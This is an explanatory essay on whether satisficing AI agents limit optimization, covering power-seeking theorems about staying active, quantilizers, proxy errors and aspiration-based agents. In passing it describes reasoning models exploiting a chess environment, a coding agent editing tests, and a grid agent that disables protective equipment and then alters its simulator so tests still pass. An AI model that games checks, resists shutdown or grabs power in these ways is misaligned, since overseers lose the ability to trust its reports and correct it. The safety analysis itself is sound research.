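A satisficer that leaves its own code alone can still build a maximizer. A commenter on the 2011 post considers this the real problem. Building a helper that gathers as many resources as it can is often a simple and effective way to reach a target. The satisficer stops once the target is met, but the helper may carry on unsupervised. The tenant's broker, who ranked every flat in the city, was harmless because his job ended when she signed the lease, but a program told to make as many paperclips as possible has no such endpoint.

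A ban on self-modification doesn't prevent this, and a better ban is hard to specify. A ban on building maximizers might not cover a machine that copies itself and makes a few paperclips each time, though enough copies could do as much damage as a maximizer. The designer would have to forbid everything of that sort in advance, in terms the agent can apply to machines that nobody has thought of yet. Commenters compared this difficulty to that of writing down a safe goal in the first place. If they are right, satisficing loses much of its appeal, because it was supposed to avoid the need to write down such a goal.

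This version of the stability claim assumes only that some acceptable plans include building a maximizer, not that maximizers do better. How often an agent would pick such a plan depends on its target and on the tools available to it. If a single function call can run a powerful general-purpose optimizer, an agent that tries easy plans first may use it even for a small task.

### Why a satisficer might resist shutdown

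Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay active and keep options open. A satisficer needn't do what is optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to satisficers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

An example with four possible outcomes illustrates their explanation. In one outcome the agent shuts down at once, and the other three require it to stay active. Suppose one of the four, chosen at random, is acceptable. The satisficer takes whichever it is, so it stays active in three cases out of four. This happens because most of the possible outcomes require activity, not because the agent likes being active or is trying to score as high as possible.

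The theorem generalizes this by counting. Take a decision rule that turns a utility function into a choice, two sets of outcomes, A and B, and every way of assigning the same utilities to different outcomes. The rule is retargetable n times from A to B if each assignment that makes it favour A can be rearranged in n ways that make it favour B. The rearranged assignments must all be allowed, and no two may be the same, even if they come from different original assignments. At least n times as many assignments therefore make the rule favour B as make it favour A. If staying active offers 500 times as many outcomes as shutting down, the ratio can be 500 to one.

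For satisficers, Turner and Tadepalli assume that the agent is equally likely to pick any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold. They also assume that B contains n copies of A, rather than just more options than A. Roughly, this means that swapping the labels of outcomes turns A into n different parts of B and leaves the whole menu unchanged.

In their example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to catch the player, who can either die or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six possible orders, death has a utility of 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. No order makes it favour death. A caption in the paper puts the share of orders that strictly favour survival at two-thirds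 for every rule considered, but the paper's own figures give one-third for the satisficer, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because it compares the orders that favour survival with those that favour death.

The same result covers agents that maximize expected utility, agents that minimize it, and any others whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities. Even a utility minimizer tends to stay alive. This tendency comes from how many outcomes are available to an agent that stays alive compared with one that doesn't, not from optimization pressure, so it isn't evidence that satisficers are really maximizers.

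The four outcomes show that making the agent less demanding doesn't help at all if it chooses at random among acceptable outcomes, but can help if it shuts down whenever shutting down is acceptable.

| Acceptable outcomes, chosen at random from four | Stays active if it picks among them at random | Stays active if it prefers shutdown when acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
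| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |

An agent that prefers shutdown singles out one outcome regardless of its utility, so the theorem for rules based on expected utility doesn't apply. A low aspiration level then does reduce the tendency. But an agent that shuts down before starting rarely achieves what people wanted, and for most useful tasks immediate shutdown won't be among the acceptable outcomes.

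Turner and Tadepalli also argue that the tendency should grow with ability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, there are far more different screens to see outside the first room than inside it, so an agent rewarded for what it sees at the end will usually have to leave. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the room, and none of the rewards they consider could make it leave. A better explorer can leave, and its behaviour changes when the rewards do. They speculate that more impressive training methods will generally be easier to redirect by changing the rewards, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove anyone will build such agents, and that they don't yet see how to apply it to some more realistic environments. They add that an agent staying active is no cause for alarm if it does so for purposes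 we share.

### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the 2021 theorem about optimal agents, and he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. He challenges the theorem's counting, for example, by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move freely among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

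The same trick works on the four outcomes. Suppose the agent can shut down in ten ways, each leaving a different message on the screen. If one of the thirteen outcomes at random is now acceptable, the satisficer stays active in only three cases out of thirteen. Either the danger is very easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that the ten shutdowns are much the same and wouldn't value them independently. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. I think this is right about the probabilities. The theorem is sound, but until someone shows that training divides the outcomes the way we did, "three cases in four" only reflects our division.

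Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the actual agent. A system that most values shutting down will shut down, even if many rearrangements of its values would have kept it running. The rearrangements matter only if the system could easily have ended up with one of them, and designers don't assign utilities at random. The theorem doesn't show whether training comes close to doing so, which would have to be settled by studying training itself.

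Thorstad also distinguishes wanting power from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Similarly, an agent that tends to keep its options open won't necessarily disempower humanity to do so. A threshold satisficer doesn't need to go that far to get nine paperclips. Unlike Thorstad, though, it has no moral constraints against robbing a bank unless someone has put them into its utility function or its search.

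*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. It concedes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they bring, so the idea can't be used to predict which one the agent will take. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

A chance at near-absolute power would attract a success maximizer even if its target were nine paperclips, because such power removes almost everything that could still go wrong. A threshold satisficer would rank taking power equal to buying the box from the stationer, since both plans are acceptable.

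## The view that satisficing can limit an AI's optimization

A threshold satisficer that would accept either buying a box of paperclips or seizing a steelworks isn't necessarily equally likely to choose each. If its search seldom turns up dangerous plans, it will seldom choose one.

### Drawing plans until one is good enough

Suppose an agent draws plans independently, one at a time, from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each candidate plan. The base distribution might be a language model trained on plans people have written. The agent scores each plan and carries out the first one that reaches its aspiration level.

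Let b(x) be the chance of drawing plan x, and let p be the acceptance probability, the chance that one draw reaches the aspiration level. The agent ends up with an acceptable plan x if it draws x first, if it rejects one plan and then draws x, if it rejects two and then draws x, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

b(x) + (1 − p)b(x) + (1 − p)²b(x) + … = b(x)/p.

The agent therefore samples from the base distribution conditioned on acceptance. This excludes unacceptable plans and preserves the relative frequencies of acceptable ones. If the base distribution contains a million plans to go to the stationer for every plan to seize a steelworks, and both are acceptable, the agent will go to the stationer a million times as often.

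Under the formula, selection can also multiply the probability of a harmful plan by at most 1/p. If one draw in five is acceptable (p = 1/5), a plan that came up once in a million draws becomes the agent's choice at most once in 200,000. Harmful plans as a group become this much more likely only if all of them are acceptable. Their share stays the same if they pass as often as other plans, and falls if they pass less often.

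If a candidate is acceptable with probability p, this kind of selection applies log₂(1/p) bits of optimization pressure, which is the number of times one would have to halve the candidates to get down to the acceptable ones. An acceptance probability of one in five is 2.3 bits, and one in a thousand is about 10. This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a similar design, the quantilizer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as an agent that draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility. A quantilizer's designer sets q and so knows the limit of 1/q in advance, whereas a satisficer's designer sets the score and then has to find out p.

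A designer can also set a known limit on a satisficer's optimization by capping the number of draws. A rule that chooses among N draws can make any plan at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw, because the plan has to appear in one of them. The limit is therefore 32 for a system that returns the best of 32 answers. It is 20 for an agent that asks a person for help after 20 failed draws, however hard its task is. A maximizer that searches every plan has no such limit, because it picks the top plan however rare that plan is.

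### One faulty plan in a thousand

These limits are useful when the agent's score is a proxy that is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is faulty, meaning that it passes every threshold but has a true value of −10. The other plans have accurate scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Chance that a draw is acceptable | Chance that the accepted plan is faulty | Expected true value |
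|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.998 | 0.3% | 33% | −2.67 |

A threshold of 0.8 raises the average value of the sound plans from 0.5 to 0.9, which easily makes up for the extra risk. Raising the threshold to 0.98 adds only 0.09 to that average but makes a faulty choice almost ten times as likely. At 0.998, a third of the accepted plans are faulty.

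Taking the highest-scoring of many plans can be worse still. If faulty plans score higher than any sound one, an agent that draws 1,000 plans and takes the one with the top score has a 63 percent chance of choosing a faulty plan. The expected true value of the plan it chooses is about −6.

### Who sets the threshold

The thresholds of 0.8, 0.98 and 0.998 are the reservation values for a uniform distribution when a draw costs 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.000002. An agent that trusted its scores and kept its threshold matched to its search cost would move down the table as computing got cheaper. Over this 10,000-fold drop in search cost, its expected value after subtracting that cost would go from 0.75 to 0.46 to −2.67, turning a useful agent into a dangerous one.

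A designer who knows about the faulty plans can do better with a fixed threshold. The best is about 0.85, even if search is free. We can find it with the same equation as before, in which the cost of one more draw equals the expected improvement. The cost here is the risk of drawing a faulty plan, which the agent would accept. Compared with continuing the search, worth r, that plan loses r + 10, so the equation is

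0.001(r + 10) = 0.999(1 − r)²/2.

The left-hand side comes to about 0.011 per draw, and faster computers don't reduce it.

Here the designer has chosen the best threshold, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer chooses the best program. So a version of the cost claim that counts the risk of faults as a cost is true of the rule. But the process claim is false of the agent, because the agent only compares each score with the threshold.

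*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains an early result of this kind. In its model, q of the agent's S possible states display a false reward. The agent chooses at random among the states that display at least δ. If n states do, its average true reward is at least δ(1 − q/n), even if every corrupt state gets through and is really worth nothing. With displayed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, n is about (1 − δ)S, and the guarantee is highest at

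δ = 1 − √(q/S).

If one state in 100 is corrupt, the agent should accept anything that displays 0.9 or more, which guarantees it about 0.81. The formula contains the share of corrupt states but no search cost.

Choosing a good threshold still requires knowing how common and how bad the faults are. If a faulty plan is worth −100 instead of −10, the best threshold in the earlier example falls to about 0.55. If it is worth −1,000, no threshold helps, because even taking the first plan has an expected value of −0.5. It would then be better not to run the agent.

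A designer who is unsure where to set the threshold should set it low. If a faulty plan is worth −10, a threshold of 0.7 still gives an expected value of 0.81, but one of 0.99 gives about zero. Watching the agent's scores won't reveal that the threshold is too high, because the scores keep rising while the true value falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about when to stop training or refining an AI system: true performance can start to fall before the proxy stops improving, so the decision requires separate evidence of quality. For example, people could check a sample of the accepted plans. At a threshold of 0.8, they would have to check about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty one.

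### How good a proxy has to be

Perhaps designers could instead make the proxy so accurate that the optimization needs no limit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate it would have to be. In their model, people assign a true value to each state of the world, and an agent has its own values, which have passed a test of similarity to the people's values. The agent's power to optimize then grows without limit. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this always drives the true value to its minimum.

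Their simplest case has a finite number of states with values from 0 to 1, and the test allows the agent to misjudge a certain share of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows a single mistake. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.

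A maximizer with these values crashes the trains every time. An agent that chose at random among all four settings would get an average true value of 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would raise that average to 0.53, and a threshold of 0.9 would lower it to 0.45. A moderate threshold is best again, but the improvement is tiny because the crash makes up a quarter of the base distribution. A base distribution learned from experienced signallers would help much more than any choice of threshold.

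The result is starker when the world varies continuously. The test now samples states at random and requires the probability that the agent's values differ from people's by more than α to be below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes, because it can match human values nearly everywhere and still give its highest value to the worst possible state and a small region around it.

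The same test does protect a satisficer that draws from the distribution the tester sampled, because the satisficer doesn't search for the spike. Accepting only draws that reach the threshold makes a large disagreement at most 1/p times as likely, so the true value is no more than α below the threshold with probability at least 1 − β/p. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.001, and one draw in five reaches a threshold of 0.8, so p is 0.2. The true value will then be at least 0.75 in at least 99.5 percent of cases.

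Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Simon's rule directly addresses this problem by setting a separate aspiration level for each attribute, so that no number of meals could make up for unhappy customers.

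All these results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues think the most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with people. They recommend quantilizers and similar designs to avoid relying on training alone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much information about human preferences a designer would have to give an agent. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two ignorant agents. One acts without any information, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other optimizes an arbitrary objective very capably, and will probably rearrange the world in some worthless way. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls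 below a safety threshold set between the performance levels of these two agents.

To stay above that threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true preferences. Here a is the highest average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an arbitrary objective would achieve. D is divided by a because an outcome the designer marked as safe may turn out to be impossible, so the designer must supply many alternatives.

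How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, and a is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. But for an agent that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes with equal values, but the groups remain unrelated, whereas real preferences have patterns that an agent could learn.

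Their second main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent under limited pressure. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalized for moving away from them. However little information about preferences the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and amount of pressure does better than having no information at all. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right amount of pressure.

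The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an agent that takes the first acceptable plan, the divergence from the base distribution is exactly log₂(1/p) bits. An agent that maximizes its score minus such a penalty instead favours the highest-scoring plans most. In the example with one faulty plan in 1,000, a threshold of 0.8 produces a divergence of 2.3 bits and makes the faulty plan five times as likely. At the same divergence, the penalized maximizer makes the faulty plan about 13 times as likely if that plan scores 1. If it scores 100, nearly a third of the agent's choices are faulty. The threshold satisficer's risk stays at 0.5 percent in both cases, because it does not favour plans that score further above the threshold.

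Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can find the right amount of optimization pressure in advance. They argue that a trained model never fully achieves its stated objective, and that the stated objective never captures everything its developers want. To study the consequences, they consider only models that score in some top fraction on the proxy, and let that fraction shrink towards zero. This is the same kind of conditioning that a satisficer applies to plans.

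The outcome depends on whether extreme scores come mainly from extreme quality or from extreme errors. If quality and errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, half of any increase in score reflects higher quality on average, and stronger selection keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, stronger selection stops helping and can eventually do harm. Mathematicians have proved such results only for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a system can go wrong in many ways that its proxy doesn't measure.

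They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, because nobody can tell beforehand where it turns harmful. But this also means that nobody can be sure a given limit, including an aspiration level, falls short of that point. The best evidence would come from checking the true quality of the system's output while optimization pressure is still low, and raising the aspiration level slowly.

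### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer that requires at least three apples would also accept six thousand. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents agents for which more isn't automatically better. The user specifies an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more quantities. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each limits both the amount and the cost.

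SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, one of the four authors, explains the simplest version, in which the expected total of one quantity must equal a target. The agent already has a model of its environment that predicts the effects of its actions. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that it could achieve from each state and after each action.
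2. In the current state, give each action its own target, as close to the current target as that action's range allows.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. See which state results, and place the new target at the same relative position in that state's range as the old one had in the action's range. Return to step 2.

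In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. If it walks, it will certainly reach the market, where it can buy one or two packs of three. If it takes public transport, it has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late and going home with nothing. Its expected number of apples can therefore be between 3 and 6 if it walks, and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport.

Suppose the target is 3, which is halfway between 2 and 4. If the agent takes the bus and reaches the market, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5, which it meets by tossing a coin to choose between one pack and two. If it arrives too late, its target drops to zero. The expected total is ⅔ × 4.5 = 3, the original target. SatisfIA proves that this works for any target within the initial range, as long as the model predicts correctly.

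The agent can meet the target by walking or by taking the bus. If it walks, it can buy one pack and have exactly three apples. If it takes the bus, it is equally likely to come home with none, three or six. The agent therefore needs a secondary criterion to choose between the two options, such as a preference for less variable results.

These secondary criteria provide much of the safety, because without them an agent could meet any feasible target in expectation by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximizing or minimizing. Armstrong found this flaw in his doubly-bounded satisficer. SatisfIA's example is an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet that target in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

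Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing among actions:

- Prefer actions that make the final total less variable.
- Avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or through a malfunction.
- Stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people do similar tasks.

Simple criteria can fail to moderate an agent's behavior. SatisfIA considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion was meant to keep the agent's target near the middle of what was still achievable, but led it to harvest six apples on each of the first two days. Another was meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, but the agent put off the work for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two. When the two criteria were added together, the agent still harvested six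 apples on the first day. All of these criteria were based on only one step ahead, so SatisfIA proposes criteria that account for later steps.

A list of safety criteria may also be incomplete, and strictly optimizing an incomplete list would bring back the original problem. Dima and colleagues therefore have the agent choose partly at random, with safer-looking actions more likely to be chosen. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

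When there are several quantities, the agent needs more than a simple range to describe what is achievable. It works out a set of reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The agent can achieve any point inside this shape by mixing those policies. At each step, it shifts the acceptable set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit inside the corresponding shape for the next action or state. It then picks one action freely, adds others that bring the average back towards the target, and gives the free choice as much probability as possible. The work at each step grows only moderately with the number of quantities, and the method needn't examine every possible policy.

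To find the achievable range, though, the one-quantity agent has to calculate what a maximizer would do. It acts on this calculation only if the target is at the top of the range, in which case it behaves exactly like a maximizer. A user who sets the target too high, or an intruder who changes it, could therefore make the agent maximize without modifying its program. SatisfIA also leaves open how to stop the agent from getting others to maximize for it.

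### Where the protection runs out

The 1/p limit offers little protection when sound plans can't reach the aspiration level. In the example with one faulty plan in 1,000, no sound plan scores above 1. An agent with an aspiration level of 1.1 would reject every sound plan and eventually accept a faulty one, if faulty plans score that high. Maier and colleagues cite a similar case, in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat fairly. A cap on the number of draws would let an agent stop without accepting a plan, and Simon's rule of lowering the aspiration level would let it accept a sound one.

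Real searches are also seldom random. A coding agent that fails a test usually revises its last attempt instead of sampling a new one, and may learn from repeated failures that editing the test is the easiest way to pass. A planner may improve one plan step by step until its score is high enough, and this process may lead it directly to plans that the score overrates. One can still calculate how often such a search would generate each plan, but the harmful plans may no longer be rare.

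Selection also adds up over a long task. If an agent chooses each of 20 steps separately, with one candidate in five acceptable each time, a harmful sequence can become up to 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) times as likely. That is 46 bits of selection, although each choice looks mild. Applying the threshold to complete plans avoids this, but complete plans are harder to generate and assess. SatisfIA notes that applying a quantilizer to complete policies soon becomes intractable in complex environments, because the number of policies grows exponentially.

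Even a small multiplier doesn't help if the base distribution is already dangerous. An agent that makes a harmful choice once in 200,000 plans will make about five in a million. Human plans may be a fairly safe base distribution for everyday work, but they contain few examples of anything beyond human ability. To do something nobody has done before, an agent needs either a very low acceptance probability or a base distribution that people know less about.

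Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about staying active also covers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. A quantilizer's protection therefore has to come from a base distribution that favours safe options, such as letting people switch the agent off.

A designer might add a safety specification, a precise list of what plans must not do, and let the agent carry out only plans that a verifier has proved to comply with it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than penalties do. Dima and colleagues' method could include such constraints, for example by requiring at least a 95 percent chance of delivering a parcel and at most a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a fire.

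But the proof covers only what is in the specification. If nobody thought to include flooding, a plan that floods the building can pass even though the verifier worked correctly. Ruling out other plans can even make that one more likely. If half of all plans fail the fire test and the flooding plan passes, the agent becomes twice as likely to choose the flooding plan.

Marklund and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem. A coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and keep passing simulation tests. Most outages happen when protective equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent makes the equipment less sensitive, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both changes once they knew about them, but they can't list every such failure in advance.

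*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that any optimized agent with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. A satisficer has less reason to take effort away from those qualities, because it gains nothing from exceeding its target, but it also has no reason to protect them. If it reaches an acceptable level of outages by fixing the software, it leaves the protective equipment as it was. But if the first acceptable plan it draws turns the equipment off, it carries out that plan.
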